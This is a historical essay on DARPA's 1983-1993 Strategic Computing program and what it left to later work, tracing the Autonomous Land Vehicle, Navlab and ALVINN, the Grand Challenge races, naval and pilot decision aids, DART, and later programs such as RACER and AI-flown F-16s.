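# What DARPA's Strategic Computing program left to military autonomy and later AI research

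## What Strategic Computing was and what remained of it in 1993

Strategic Computing was a research program run from 1983 to 1993 by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds early, risky technology research for the US Department of Defense. Its goal was machine intelligence, meaning computers that could see, understand speech, reason about a problem and act on the answer. DARPA's managers planned to fund chips, computers, artificial intelligence (AI) software and military applications at the same time, then combine the results. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), the main history of the program, puts its cost at about $1 billion on top of DARPA's existing spending on computer research. The program produced useful technology but did not achieve machine intelligence.

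The US government set up DARPA, then called ARPA, in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. Its staff choose projects, write contracts with universities and companies, and try to hand proven ideas over to the armed services or industry. In 1981 it had 147 employees and a budget of $576 million. Strategic Computing began in its Information Processing Techniques Office, which since 1962 had paid for much of American AI research and for the ARPANET, the computer network that led to the Internet.

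### Why the program began and what it cost

Robert Kahn, an electrical engineer who had helped design the ARPANET, took over the office in 1979. He wanted to restore its budget for basic research, and he believed that large advances were close in chips, AI, and computers with many processors working in parallel. In October 1981, Japan's trade ministry announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build computers with human-like intelligence. Japanese firms had already challenged American carmakers and electronics companies, and many in Congress feared they would do the same in computing.

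Kahn and DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, were less afraid of Japan. They went there and came back thinking that the Japanese were well behind and on the wrong technical path. Cooper later admitted that he had "unabashedly" played up the threat in private talks with members of Congress. The Japanese threat therefore better explains why Congress funded the program than what DARPA chose to build.

Ronald Reagan's defense buildup, which Cooper helped to plan, also favored the program. Defense outlays rose 18 percent from 1981 to 1982, or 9 percent after inflation, according to *Computer technology*, John Alic's 2003 review in Issues in Science and Technology. The review corrects Roland and Shiman's claim that Reagan practically doubled defense spending in his first year. Even the smaller increase left room for a large new program, and Reagan signed Strategic Computing's first appropriation in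 December 1983.

DARPA planned to spend about $600 million in the first five years, starting at $50 million a year and levelling off at $150 million. It spent $49.1 million in 1984, the first year. Companies received 48 percent of that, universities 43 percent and other laboratories the rest. By the end of 1985 DARPA was funding 92 projects at 60 institutions.

### The technology base and the three applications

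Kahn drew the program as a pyramid. The bottom layer was shared services, such as networks and a facility that made chips to researchers' designs. The layers above it were chips, then computers, then AI software for vision, speech, language and reasoning. Together, these layers formed the technology base, research that could serve many purposes. Three military applications were at the top, one each for the Army, Navy and Air Force.

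| Application | Service | Intended job | AI research it needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous Land Vehicle (ALV) | Army | Drive across country without a crew, scout a target and report back | Vision, expert systems |
| Pilot's Associate | Air Force | Advise a fighter pilot on threats, tactics, flight plans and the state of the aircraft | Speech, expert systems |
| Battle Management | Navy | Help commanders assess enemy forces, compare options and write plans | Language, speech, expert systems |

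The choice of vehicle depended on winning over the services as well as on the research. Kahn had first proposed an underwater vehicle, but the Navy was already doing secret research on underwater navigation, so he agreed to a land vehicle for the Army.

All three applications depended on expert systems, which are programs that apply rules taken from human specialists to a narrow task. An expert system combines a store of facts and if-then rules with an "inference engine", a program that applies those rules to a new case. The first well-known example was DENDRAL, which Edward Feigenbaum's group at Stanford University built in the 1960s. The group interviewed two scientists about how they identified a molecule from mass spectrometer readings, then wrote the scientists' steps down as rules. With these rules, the program could identify a molecule from new readings.

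By the early 1980s companies were making money from expert systems. Digital Equipment Corporation used one to configure customers' computers and estimated that it saved $40 million a year. But collecting the rules for a system was slow. MYCIN, a system for medical diagnosis, had taken twenty person-years for 475 rules, and a system for another subject needed a new set. DARPA wanted to avoid this work with what Roland and Shiman call a "generic expert system", a ready-made reasoning program that users in any field could use by adding only their own knowledge.

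Machine vision, the other capability the ALV needed, means getting a computer to work out what is in a picture. The software has to turn the numbers from a camera into an internal description of shapes and surfaces, then match that description against stored information about objects such as chairs or roads. By 1983, researchers could do some of this in the laboratory. They hoped that parallel computers and stored knowledge about the world would let a machine do it outdoors, in three dimensions, and fast enough to steer a vehicle.

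### Push against pull

Kahn and Cooper agreed on the goal but not on how to reach it. Kahn believed in technology push, which meant paying good researchers to advance chips, computers and AI, and letting uses emerge from whatever they found. He thought nobody could predict what the results would be or when they would come. He liked to say that demanding such predictions was like asking Lewis and Clark to describe their discoveries before setting out.

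Cooper believed in technology pull, which meant choosing a demanding military task, setting dates, and expecting the research to meet its demands. He had run a NASA space center, where managers worked to fixed goals and schedules. He also had to sell the program to Congress, and he thought "technology base" would mean little to people outside computing.

DARPA had had this argument before. In the 1960s it funded AI research at a few universities generously and with hardly any conditions. George Heilmeier, its director from 1975 to 1977, demanded milestones and practical products instead, and cut most of the money for speech research when that research missed its targets. Kahn wanted to undo some of the damage this had done, while Cooper, like Heilmeier, wanted to know what the money would produce.

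Successive drafts of the plan moved from Kahn's view towards Cooper's. Kahn's first proposal, of September 1982, left most military applications to a later program. His draft of May 1983 included them, but allotted them only $130.5 million of a proposed $689 million. That autumn, while Kahn was in the hospital, Cooper had the computer scientist Lynn Conway rewrite the plan. In Conway's version, which DARPA issued in October, the applications set the requirements for the AI software, which set those for the computers, which in turn set those for the chips. The ALV, for instance, would need an expert system with about 6,500 rules, running at 7,000 rules per second. Existing systems had about 2,000 rules and ran at 50 to 100 rules per second.

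The plan required the people building an application to tell researchers what they needed and then use what the researchers made. But DARPA started the applications and the research at the same time. An engineer designing the vehicle in 1985 needed a computer and vision software immediately, while the research meant to supply them was still years from finished.

Strategic Computing's applications could be planned around technology that did not exist yet or built with what was already on the market. DARPA's planners took the first approach when they assigned battle simulations to the Butterfly, a new parallel computer, well before its evaluation, due in 1986. The second approach meant that the application did not drive the development of new technology. Martin Marietta, which built the Autonomous Land Vehicle (ALV), leaned towards buying. The company had to pass a series of public demonstrations,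 and its engineers avoided many of the new components for fear of failing at them. Roland and Shiman conclude that the vehicle stifled technology instead of advancing it, and used up money that might have done more good in the technology base.

Better management would have helped, but probably not enough. The plan depended on breakthroughs arriving on schedule, and researchers could guarantee a date only for results that were not very ambitious. Applications that relied on more ambitious research all needed a fallback, and a team with a working fallback had less reason to wait for the research. Starting the research a few years earlier would have eased the problem, but Cooper would then have had much less to show Congress.

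The program was poorly managed. Conway, Cooper and Kahn all left DARPA in 1985, and nobody took over adjusting the applications when research came in late or turned out better than expected. Two DARPA offices were paying for overlapping work on vision and route planning. Saul Amarel, the AI researcher who succeeded Kahn, did not blame the practice of using applications to drive research, which he thought was a good way to get scattered AI projects to work together. In 1986 he persuaded DARPA to merge the two offices.

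### How the program ended

By then money was short. *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI*, by the defense researcher Emma Salisbury (2020), describes two rounds of cuts. At the end of 1985 Congress cut Pentagon research funding, and DARPA lost $47.5 million. Soon afterwards the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, a law meant to balance the federal budget, forced automatic cuts of $11.7 billion for 1986, half of them in defense. Reagan exempted military personnel and the Strategic Defense Initiative, his missile-defense program, so other defense spending was cut more deeply.

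DARPA's managers were also losing faith in general-purpose AI. Amarel doubted that one system could serve many tasks. He thought vision software for driving would probably be of little use on an assembly line. DARPA had hired two young California companies, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, to develop a generic expert system, and their results supported his doubt. Teknowledge delivered its software late and could not sell it. IntelliCorp's researchers improved several features but never got them to work together in one product.

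Jack Schwartz, a mathematician and computer scientist who replaced Amarel in 1987, was even harsher. He had argued in print that expert systems worked because of clever programming for narrow problems, and that AI had found no general principles to build on. He told both companies to expect no further support once their current funding ran out. His reasoning about expert systems was sound. More computing power had not made them general, and even Feigenbaum eventually conceded that the first generation was narrow and brittle.

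Meanwhile the work on parallel computers was going well. Its best-known product was the Connection Machine, which Danny Hillis, a founder of Thinking Machines, had invented for AI. From 1987 the manager of this work, Stephen Squires, pushed instead for very fast scientific calculation, with a target of a trillion operations per second. A draft plan for a second phase of Strategic Computing, which DARPA never released, reduced machine intelligence to a part of "software". According to Salisbury, the program disappears from annual reports and congressional testimony after 1988, and its AI goals were gone by 1990. High-performance computing, a multi-agency program for supercomputers and networks, replaced Strategic Computing.

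In 1993 DARPA had parallel computers, but they had few commercial buyers, and Thinking Machines went bankrupt the next year. It also had speech and language software good enough to leave the laboratory, custom-built expert systems, and vision software that worked in limited settings. The ALV was gone, and the two decision aids had left parts and prototypes. DARPA had no general-purpose reasoning system and no machine that combined all the program's technologies.

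### The verdicts, and what counts as descent

Roland and Shiman conclude that "the connection failed," meaning that many of the components succeeded but DARPA never joined them into the intelligent machine it had promised. They add that its managers learned from this, dropped the weak parts and rebuilt the strong ones as high-performance computing. They thought it was too soon to judge the longer-term results.

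Salisbury is less forgiving, arguing that the program over-promised and under-delivered and that a few useful results did not make it a success. She largely agrees with Roland and Shiman on the facts but applies a different standard, measuring the results against the money spent and the promises made. Alic, in Issues in Science and Technology, thought it misleading to call the program a failure, partly because military technology can take 15 or 20 years to reach the field. That was a fair caution in 2003, but the program still failed to meet its original goal. DARPA had set itself ten years to reach machine intelligence, and it gave up the attempt before they were over.

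Much of this account relies on one book, which DARPA commissioned in the early 1990s. The agency then argued at length with Roland's university, Duke, over who would control the findings. A new office director, Howard Frank, decided that a favorable history would look like a whitewash and that a critical one would give the agency's enemies ammunition. He cancelled the contract, relented, and then withdrew the money again. Roland finished the book without DARPA's support. It is hardly an official history, but it was written without full access to DARPA's files and relies heavily on interviews and on papers from former employees' attics and garages.

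Whether Strategic Computing succeeded is a separate question from whether it led to anything later. A later program, however closely it resembles Strategic Computing, is a direct descendant only if there is a documented trail of people, funding or technology from one to the other.

High-performance computing clearly grew out of Strategic Computing, since Squires and other DARPA managers carried the program's work on parallel computers into it. The Internet developed separately. Kahn and Vinton Cerf had worked out its basic protocols in the 1970s, and Barry Leiner, who managed DARPA's network research in 1983, chose not to take Strategic Computing money. The Strategic Defense Initiative was only partly connected to Strategic Computing. Cooper claimed to have named both programs, and many people at the time thought they were one scheme, but the clearest link is some research on gallium arsenide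 chips that DARPA handed over to the Initiative in 1984.

Even when a technology can be clearly traced to its origin, someone else might have built it anyway. That is a real possibility in computing, where competition over personal computers, which Kahn had not foreseen, eventually funded far more research than DARPA's billion dollars did.

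## Self-driving military vehicles, from the 1985 road test to the Grand Challenges

The ALV's influence is easier to trace than that of most of Strategic Computing, because people who worked on or around it went on building robot vehicles for decades. Martin Marietta, an aerospace company, won the ALV contract in August 1984, for $10.6 million over 42 months. The University of Maryland supplied the first vision software. DARPA soon added a demonstration in May 1985, six months before the first one in the plan, which gave the company nine months to get a vehicle running. It built an eight-wheeled fiberglass box, ten feet high, with a video camera on top and racks of computers inside. The vehicle had to follow a kilometer of paved road near Denver.

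### How the vehicle steered

The company's engineers, Lowrie, Thomas and colleagues (1985), in *The Autonomous Land Vehicle (ALV) Preliminary Road-Following Demonstration*, describe a loop that the vehicle repeated as it drove:

1. The camera took a color picture. Software combined the red, green and blue parts to make the pavement stand out, blurred away its texture, and marked each pixel as road or not road.
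2. The software traced the border between the two regions to find the road's edges.
3. Geometry turned the edges into positions on the ground, on the assumption that the road just ahead was level with the vehicle and that its edges ran parallel. This produced a "scene model", a short list of points along the middle of the road. Each point had a confidence score, which fell if the calculated road width differed from the known width.
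4. A second program compared the new scene model with the previous path and threw it out if they disagreed badly. Otherwise it drew a smooth curve through the points, called the reference trajectory.
5. Every 40 milliseconds, a third program compared the vehicle's position and heading with that curve and corrected the steering.

A scene model took 2.4 seconds to produce, far too long to steer by directly, so the vehicle drove along one curve while its computers worked out the next. If processing took T seconds, each curve was ready T seconds after the camera took the picture and had to last another T seconds until the next curve was ready. The curve therefore had to be longer than the distance the vehicle travelled in 2T seconds.

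Accuracy limited the length of the curve. The engineers wanted the vehicle to stay within half a meter of the centerline, and they estimated the steering error at 0.3 meters plus 0.02 meters for every meter of curve, so the curve could be at most 10 meters long. At the planned speed of 5 km/h, that length allowed 3.6 seconds for processing, so 2.4 seconds was short enough. But by the same calculation, a processing time of 2.4 seconds limited the vehicle to about 7.5 km/h, and the next demonstration called for 10 km/h. Two Army researchers, Leighty and Lane (1985), report in *Developing Technologies for Army Autonomous Land Vehicles* that the vehicle reached 10 km/h later that year with a processing time of 1.75 seconds, almost exactly what the calculation requires for that speed.

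In the May run the vehicle covered 1,016 meters in 1,060 seconds, according to Roland and Shiman. That is an average of 3.5 km/h, or 2.1 miles per hour, slower than a normal walk. Leighty and Lane give 5 km/h and Lockheed Martin, the company's successor, gives 3 miles per hour, but both figures match the planned speed and may repeat it. The vehicle drove 870 meters under visual control and the rest using a surveyed map of the track, which the rules allowed for up to a quarter of the distance.

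### What broke, and why DARPA canceled it

The software distinguished the road from the roadside mainly by color. *Video Road-Following for the Autonomous Land Vehicle* (Turk, Morgenthaler and colleagues, 1987) explains that the pavement near Denver looked bluish and the dirt beside it reddish, so subtracting the blue image from the red one separated them. This worked until heavy vehicles tracked dirt onto the pavement. Shadows and fresh tarmac patches also caused errors, and in the fall the low sun made polished pebbles in the road surface glitter into the camera, so results on the same road could be good one day and poor the next.

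The geometry also caused trouble. Maryland's original method assumed that the edges of the road were parallel, and a pothole at one edge could make the road seem to fold back over the vehicle. Martin Marietta replaced it with a "flat-earth" method, which was fast but made the road appear to widen or narrow on hills. A "hill-and-dale" method corrected for slopes by assuming a constant road width, but it went wrong on banked curves and at intersections. Maryland had a fourth method that could handle curves, but it ran too slowly on the vehicle's computers. The engineers had hoped for one program that could follow any road, but they were collecting separate programs for particular kinds of road.

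The vehicle improved more slowly than planned. The engineers' 1985 schedule called for it to drive 20 kilometers at 20 km/h in 1986, on a route with obstacles. In June 1986 it drove 4.5 kilometers at up to 10 km/h. That October it steered around obstacles and reached 20 km/h on a clear stretch.

Martin Marietta was almost always preparing for a demonstration, and before one of them it ran more than 400 tests in two months. It chose software that would meet the next milestone, including an obstacle-avoidance program so specialized that it worked on roads but not in a parking lot. DARPA had also meant the vehicle to be a test bed for university researchers' vision programs, but the company had little time for the researchers. Its computers did not run Unix, the operating system the universities used, and were not connected to the ARPANET. The emphasis on speed also displaced research best done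 slowly, such as finding better ways to divide an image into regions.

By 1987 the vehicle was much better. That summer a team from Hughes, another contractor, used it to make the first cross-country drive in which an autonomous vehicle chose its own route from a digital map and its sensors. At its yearly demonstration in November, it averaged 14 km/h and drove around plastic trash cans. The next day a panel of DARPA officials and researchers reviewed the program. Takeo Kanade, a vision researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, praised the company's work but called the program "too much demo-driven". DARPA dropped the milestones and kept the vehicle only as a test bed.

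Few researchers used the ALV test bed. Most preferred to take recorded images back to their own laboratories, and the test bed alone would cost $3–4 million a year. The Army might have rescued the project. Leighty and Lane had described a partnership in which the Army's tank command would adapt DARPA's technology, so some Army engineers were interested. But the Army had no formal requirement for a robot combat vehicle and had put little into this one. DARPA canceled the ALV in April 1988, days after Clinton Kelly, the manager who had championed it, left the agency.

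The demonstrations were only one cause of the vehicle's problems. Carnegie Mellon's researchers, who had far more freedom, also found that no single vision program could handle every road. The demonstration schedule left Martin Marietta very little time to work on that problem.

### Navlab and a network that learned to steer

Ronald Ohlander, who managed DARPA's vision research, had expected the company to be too busy for experiments. He also wanted to see what a university could do with much less money. In 1985 he backed a Carnegie Mellon proposal to turn a Chevrolet van into a moving laboratory called Navlab. The university offered two vans for less than $1.2 million, but budget cuts reduced this to one. William "Red" Whittaker's engineering group converted the van, and Charles Thorpe led the work on road following. Navlab had room for its computers and for the graduate students who repaired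 them.

Navlab was a Strategic Computing project that outlived the program. At first it moved at ten centimeters per second. Nobody expected it to impress Congress, so its researchers could try slow or unreliable methods and improve them later. Some of their software, including a route planner and an obstacle detector, reached the ALV in 1986.

Its best-known experiment was ALVINN, a neural network built by Dean Pomerleau in 1988. A neural network learns from examples by adjusting the strength of the connections between many simple units, so nobody had to specify what a road edge looked like. Pomerleau's paper *ALVINN* describes 1,217 input units: 960 for a tiny camera image, 256 for readings from a laser range finder, and one for whether the road had been lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous image. These fed 29 units in a middle layer, which fed 45 output units representing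 steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. The vehicle turned in the direction of the most active output unit.

Pomerleau trained the network on 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads, each paired with the correct direction. On new artificial pictures, it came within two units of the right answer about 90 percent of the time. It then drove Navlab along 400 meters of wooded path at half a meter per second, in sunny weather. Carnegie Mellon's conventional software drove the same path twice as fast, but it ran on a more powerful computer and had taken many months to develop, compared with half an hour of training for the network.

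Pomerleau's neural network had weaknesses that hand-written rules might have avoided. At a fork, it could favor both branches and swing between them. Pomerleau also foresaw that a network trained only on good driving would not learn to recover from mistakes. Later versions learned from a person's driving.

Roland and Shiman write that Strategic Computing "discounted" neural networks, and its planners had not chosen them as one of the program's methods. But ALVINN, Pomerleau's neural network, is still a direct descendant of the program. His paper credits the program's road-following contract as one of several sources of funding, and he trained the network on Warp, a parallel computer that the program had helped to develop.

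In 1995 Pomerleau and Todd Jochem, a doctoral student, took a later vehicle, a minivan, across the United States. By then Pomerleau had replaced ALVINN with a new program, RALPH, which found the road from lane markings, curbs, oil spots and ruts in snow. Jochem's account, published by Crowe (2015) in *Back to the Future*, says the minivan drove itself for 2,797 of 2,849 miles. The computer only steered, however, while the researchers worked the throttle and brake, according to the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Navlab 5* page. Jochem's account gives both Washington and Pittsburgh as the starting point, while the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute (2015) gives Pittsburgh.

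The trip was linked to Strategic Computing through the people involved, but hardly through funding. The equipment cost less than $20,000, companies donated much of it, and the pair sold T-shirts to help pay for food and hotels.

Researchers outside Carnegie Mellon were also developing self-driving vehicles. In 1987, when the ALV's top speed was still 20 km/h, a van built by Ernst Dickmanns, an engineer at the German military's university in Munich, drove itself at 96 km/h on an empty autobahn. Self-driving research would have gone ahead without DARPA, though different people would probably have led it in the United States.

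### The Army's own programs and the law of 2000

DARPA returned to robot vehicles in the early 1990s, after the Gulf War had raised interest in unmanned weapons. Demo I covered remote-controlled vehicles, and Demo II, which began in 1992, covered self-driving ones. Demo II held demonstrations, as the ALV program had, but this time the Army helped run and fund the work. Demo II also paid for Carnegie Mellon's Navlab II, an Army Humvee that reached 62 miles per hour on the highway using neural networks. The link to Strategic Computing is unusually clear here because the research group and funding agency were the same. Demo III, led by the Army, tested small robot scouts off-road until the early 2000s.

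In October 2000 Congress set the armed forces a goal of making one-third of deep-strike aircraft unmanned by 2010 and one-third of operational ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015. The law covered "unmanned, remotely controlled technology", so a vehicle steered by a soldier with a radio would have counted, although people often describe the law as a demand for self-driving vehicles. The Army fell far short of the ground-vehicle target, but the law gave DARPA a reason to try something new. Congress had already authorized the agency in 1999 to award cash prizes for research.

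### The three races

DARPA announced an open race for vehicles with nobody on board and nobody controlling them from outside.

| Race | Course | Time limit | Top prize | Finishers | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2004 | 142 miles of desert, California to Nevada | 10 hours | $1 million | None of 15 | None |
| October 2005 | 132 miles of desert in Nevada | 10 hours | $2 million | 5 of 23, 4 of them within the limit | Stanford's Stanley, 6 h 54 min |
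| November 2007 | About 60 miles of streets on a closed California air base | 6 hours | $2 million | 6 of 11 | Carnegie Mellon's Boss, 4 h 10 min |

In both desert races, teams received the route as a computer file two hours before the start. It listed closely spaced waypoints, the width of the permitted corridor and the speed limits. The vehicles had to stay in the corridor and avoid obstacles. In 2004 Carnegie Mellon's Sandstorm went the farthest, but it got stuck after a little over seven miles. DARPA did not award the prize. It doubled the amount and held the race again in 2005, when Sandstorm finished 11 minutes behind Stanley. The 2007 race, the Urban Challenge, added traffic. Vehicles had to merge, park, take turns at intersections and obey California's traffic laws among human drivers and other robots.

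Stanley averaged about 19 miles per hour in 2005, nine times the ALV's speed in May 1985, over a course 200 times as long. Waypoints and satellite positioning already gave Stanley a good idea of where the road went, though the ALV could also fall back on a map of its track. Stanley measured the ground ahead with five laser scanners, whereas the ALV made its first run with only a camera. Stanley's processors were also far faster. DARPA had estimated in 1983 that the ALV's vision system would eventually need at least 10 billion instructions per second, when computers could manage 30 to 40 million. Much of the difference between the two vehicles came from cheaper computing and better sensors, which the ALV's engineers could not have obtained.

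Stanley did use its camera in a way that would have helped them. The lasers identified safe ground nearby, and the software learned what that ground looked like and searched for the same colors farther ahead. Because it kept relearning, changes in light or surface affected it much less than they had affected a program with a fixed definition of road color.

### Did a race avoid the ALV's faults?

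In a race, several teams attempt the same task and are judged by the same rule. The main advantage over a contractor's demonstration was that DARPA could continue after a failure. If the ALV had stopped after five percent of its course in front of officials and reporters, the program would have been in serious trouble. In 2004 every vehicle failed in public, and DARPA held a better race 19 months later. The teams could also take different risks, and no company had to combine parts from a dozen laboratories.

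The races still produced specialized vehicles. Those in the 2005 race were built for desert tracks without traffic, and Carnegie Mellon had people refine its route by hand in the two hours before the start. This made sense for a race but did little to develop a vehicle that could find its own way. DARPA responded by changing the task to driving on streets with traffic, which made much of the desert preparation useless.

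Prizes also depend on earlier research that someone else has paid for. Carnegie Mellon entered in 2004 with two decades of experience, much of it funded by DARPA. For the Urban Challenge, DARPA gave 11 teams up to $1 million each in advance, so the races were not purely prize contests. The agency has since used prizes for disaster-response robots, underground exploration and software that finds and repairs security flaws.

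### Commercial cars and RACER

Whittaker, whose group had converted the first Navlab van, led Carnegie Mellon's team in all three races. Chris Urmson, his technical director in 2007, had been his student. Sebastian Thrun, who led Stanford's team, had taught at Carnegie Mellon until 2003. Google hired Thrun and Urmson for its self-driving car project, which began in 2009 and later became Waymo. Urmson later helped found Aurora, which makes self-driving trucks. In 2015 Uber based its self-driving research in Pittsburgh and hired many of Carnegie Mellon's roboticists.

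The methods have more mixed origins. Early commercial cars relied on detailed maps and on spinning laser scanners. The scanners came out of the races, where most of the 2007 finishers used one developed by David Hall, who had himself competed in the desert. The ALV had carried a laser scanner from late 1985, but any influence on the later scanners is undocumented. ALVINN's influence is better documented. Nvidia's engineers named it as a forerunner in 2016, when they trained a much larger network to steer a car directly from camera images.

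DARPA returned to off-road driving with RACER, a program it announced in 2020 to develop vehicles that could cross rough country about as fast as a human driver. The first three teams were from Carnegie Mellon, the University of Washington and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. In trials in Texas in late 2023, RACER's lighter vehicles drove more than 150 miles with nobody aboard, at up to 30 miles per hour, through trees, brush and creek crossings. DARPA also began testing the software on a 12-ton tracked vehicle.

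The Army has been more willing to buy self-driving technology than it was in 1988, but not consistently. In 2024 it hired Overland AI, a company founded by members of the Washington team, to supply driving software for its planned Robotic Combat Vehicle. It halted that vehicle's program in 2025. Later that year it chose Overland AI and two other companies to make its Infantry Squad Vehicle, a light troop carrier, drive itself, with prototypes due in 2026.

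## Decision aids for commanders and pilots, and shared tests for speech and language

The Navy was using a product of Strategic Computing while Martin Marietta was still preparing the ALV for its demonstrations. Battle Management had two naval projects, one at the Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Pearl Harbor and one aboard the aircraft carrier Carl Vinson. DARPA planned five expert systems for Pearl Harbor to track the readiness of the fleet, compare it with enemy forces, simulate campaigns, draft operational plans and help with wider strategy.

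### A live copy of headquarters data

The developers set up their computers in a room near the operations center and fed them the same data that headquarters received, but isolated them so that a mistake could not affect real operations. Naval officers and technicians tried each version and told the developers what to change. The Navy set the requirements, so DARPA did not have to guess what a fleet commander needed.

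The first of the five was the Force Requirements Expert System (FRESH), which Texas Instruments installed in June 1986. *Task-Oriented, Naturally Elicited Speech (TONE) Database for the Force Requirements Expert System*, by a naval officer (Larson, 1988), describes its three main jobs. It checked the readiness ratings that ships reported and alerted the staff when a low rating might weaken the fleet. When asked, it recommended other ships to fill the gap. It also calculated how much fuel those ships would use.

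By 1987, according to Roland and Shiman, FRESH took 90 minutes to do work that usually took the staff 15 hours. The Navy was using it routinely to monitor its ships in the Pacific. The comparison measures speed, not whether the recommendations were better than the staff's, and it covers only one of the five systems. Work on the second began in August 1987, nearly a year late, and the other three had not been started. Roland and Shiman credit Battle Management with giving the Navy two useful expert systems.

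Carnegie Mellon, which developed the system for the Carl Vinson, had a harder time getting realistic data. Much of the information was secret, and the university's researchers neither had security clearances nor wanted them, so they made up data that they hoped looked right. Twice a year they sent the software to a Navy laboratory in San Diego, where staff added the real information and then removed it before sending the software back. The system could not keep up with events in real time, but the Navy found it useful enough to take on a six-month cruise.

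### Typed questions at Pearl Harbor

Officers at Pearl Harbor normally relied on two operators, on duty around the clock, to query the fleet's databases, according to Weischedel, Scha and colleagues in *Research and Development in Natural Language Processing at BBN Laboratories*. Their company, Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), supplied a program called IRUS that would let officers ask questions themselves in ordinary English. Its vocabulary of about 5,000 words included ships' names and naval terms.

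The Good Science Project, a science-policy group, mistakenly describes IRUS in its history of the program as a speech recognition system with more than 90 percent accuracy. IRUS took typed questions. *Out of the Laboratory*, by its developers Weischedel, Walker and colleagues, discusses how well it could handle what "a navy user types", and it could correct some typing errors. According to Larson, the Navy was still only considering voice input for FRESH in September 1988. The 5,000-word vocabulary therefore cannot be compared with those of speech recognition systems, which first had to work out which words a person had said.

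IRUS analyzed the grammar of a question, turned its meaning into a logical formula, and translated the formula into database commands. BBN kept the general rules of English separate from the naval dictionary and the details of the database. This made it easier to move the program to a new subject, and the grammar needed few changes beyond those for military date and time formats. But Navy staff still had to collect and enter the specialized vocabulary and rules by hand for each new subject, as the builders of expert systems did. In spring 1986, the vocabulary and rules covered only a small part of the database.

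This work later contributed to speech research. *Research and Development in Natural Language Understanding* (Weischedel, 1989) reports that BBN used the grammar and other parts of Janus, the successor to IRUS, in its spoken-language systems.

### The Pilot's Associate

The Pilot's Associate was meant for fighter pilots, who might need an answer in seconds rather than the 90 minutes a fleet planner could wait. In February 1986 DARPA and the Air Force chose two teams to build it. Lockheed led one, with $13.2 million, and McDonnell Aircraft led the other, with $8.8 million. Each company paid half the cost of its work, hoping this would help it win the contract for the Air Force's next fighter.

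The Pilot's Associate had five expert systems, which Banks and Lizza (1991) describe in *Pilot's Associate*. One assessed the situation outside the aircraft, and another checked the aircraft itself. A third planned the mission, a fourth planned tactics, and the fifth communicated with the pilot.

Each system had its own objective, so their advice to the pilot could conflict. The tactics planner might recommend a burst of speed to escape a missile, for example, while the mission planner advised saving fuel. To settle such conflicts, Lockheed's engineers developed a plan-and-goal graph, which was meant to infer what the pilot was trying to do. The graph links broad goals, such as surviving an attack, to plans that could achieve them, and those plans to smaller goals and individual actions. The software looks for a plan that would explain the pilot's actions, which is difficult because one action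 can fit several plans. If the pilot turns sharply and releases flares, the likely plan is to evade a missile, and the other systems can adjust their advice accordingly.

In March 1988 Lockheed tested its system in a cockpit simulation. The system dealt with a stuck fuel valve, revised the mission plan, advised the pilot on evasive action and released flares. But it took 180 minutes to compute 30 minutes of flight, so it was six times too slow for use in the air. The team was not alarmed, because it expected much faster parallel computers by about 1990.

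Soon afterwards the program changed direction, and the Pilot's Associate team had to produce a working system for an existing aircraft, using computers already available. A presidential commission had recommended in 1986 that DARPA do more to turn research into equipment the services could use. The Good Science Project presents the change as the Air Force's choice after a successful test. Roland and Shiman, drawing on the recollections of Carl Lizza, an Air Force scientist on the program, describe it as an order from DARPA that shocked the people working on it.

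Under this pressure the engineers chose safer, more conventional software. Officials called the final demonstration, in June 1992, an "unqualified success", but Lizza thought the cockpit displays were "anything but intelligent or intuitive". No version had entered service by the end of the decade.

In their 1991 paper, Lizza and Sheila Banks, the program's chief engineer, emphasized technical problems. The Good Science Project quotes their comment that the program "often needed nonexistent technology". The program lacked adequate methods for reasoning about uncertain information and for modeling a pilot, suitable development tools, and a good way to check that a large expert system would behave correctly. Faster computers would have solved none of these problems. The change of direction probably made the final system worse, but the original plan would still have depended on research that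 nobody had done.

### DART and the claim that it paid for AI research

DARPA had more success with another planning aid, the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART). To move an army, planners work from a long list of units and cargo, with a destination and a date for each. DART let them edit the list on a screen and check whether the available ships and aircraft could deliver everything on time. If not, they changed the plan and checked again.

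BBN and another company, ISX, built a prototype of DART in eight weeks in the winter of 1990–1991. US Transportation Command used it during the Gulf War to help plan the movement of forces from Europe to Saudi Arabia. Roland and Shiman list DART among the applications DARPA added to Strategic Computing as the program went on.

DART is best known for the claim that it repaid the cost of AI research, but accounts differ on which costs it repaid:

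- Roland and Shiman write that it "is said to" have justified all the spending on AI during Strategic Computing.
- A US Commerce Department report of the 1990s gave a much larger figure, everything the US government had invested in AI over 30 years.
- Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook on AI also gives 30 years, but counts only DARPA's investment. It attributes the claim to DARPA itself.

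The claim that DART repaid decades of research therefore traces back to DARPA, which had spent the money and had an interest in showing that it was well spent. No known published audit supports any version of the claim. An auditor would need to estimate how much the military would have spent without DART and compare the saving with the cost of the research. Even that cost is uncertain, since Roland and Shiman never found a full accounting for Strategic Computing. DART was probably very useful, but the claim is unproven.

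### Later assistants and AI-flown fighters

The Pilot's Associate had a fairly direct successor in the Army's Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate of the 1990s. Some of the same specialists worked on it, and it used a similar method to infer what a helicopter crew was trying to do. The Army flight-tested it on an Apache.

In 2003 DARPA began the Personalized Assistant that Learns, a program to develop software that could help with office work and adapt to its user. SRI International, a research institute in California, ran the program's largest project and in 2007 set up a company called Siri, which Apple bought in 2010. *DARPA's Impact on AI* (Brachman, Gunning and Burke, 2020), written by three people who had worked at DARPA, places this work in a DARPA effort to build assistants that goes back to the 1960s. The program's link to Siri is well supported, but its link to the Pilot's Associate is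 much weaker. The two had the same sponsor and a similar ambition, but the paper itself says that the Pilot's Associate did not succeed and that decades of more fragmented research followed.

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution program, which began in 2019, went beyond advising fighter pilots and developed software that flies the aircraft. Much of this software learns by reinforcement learning, in which a program practices in simulation and is rewarded for good results. In August 2020 one such program beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights, although it had perfect information about the other aircraft's position. In 2023 AI software flew a modified F-16, with safety pilots aboard, in practice dogfights against a human-piloted F-16.

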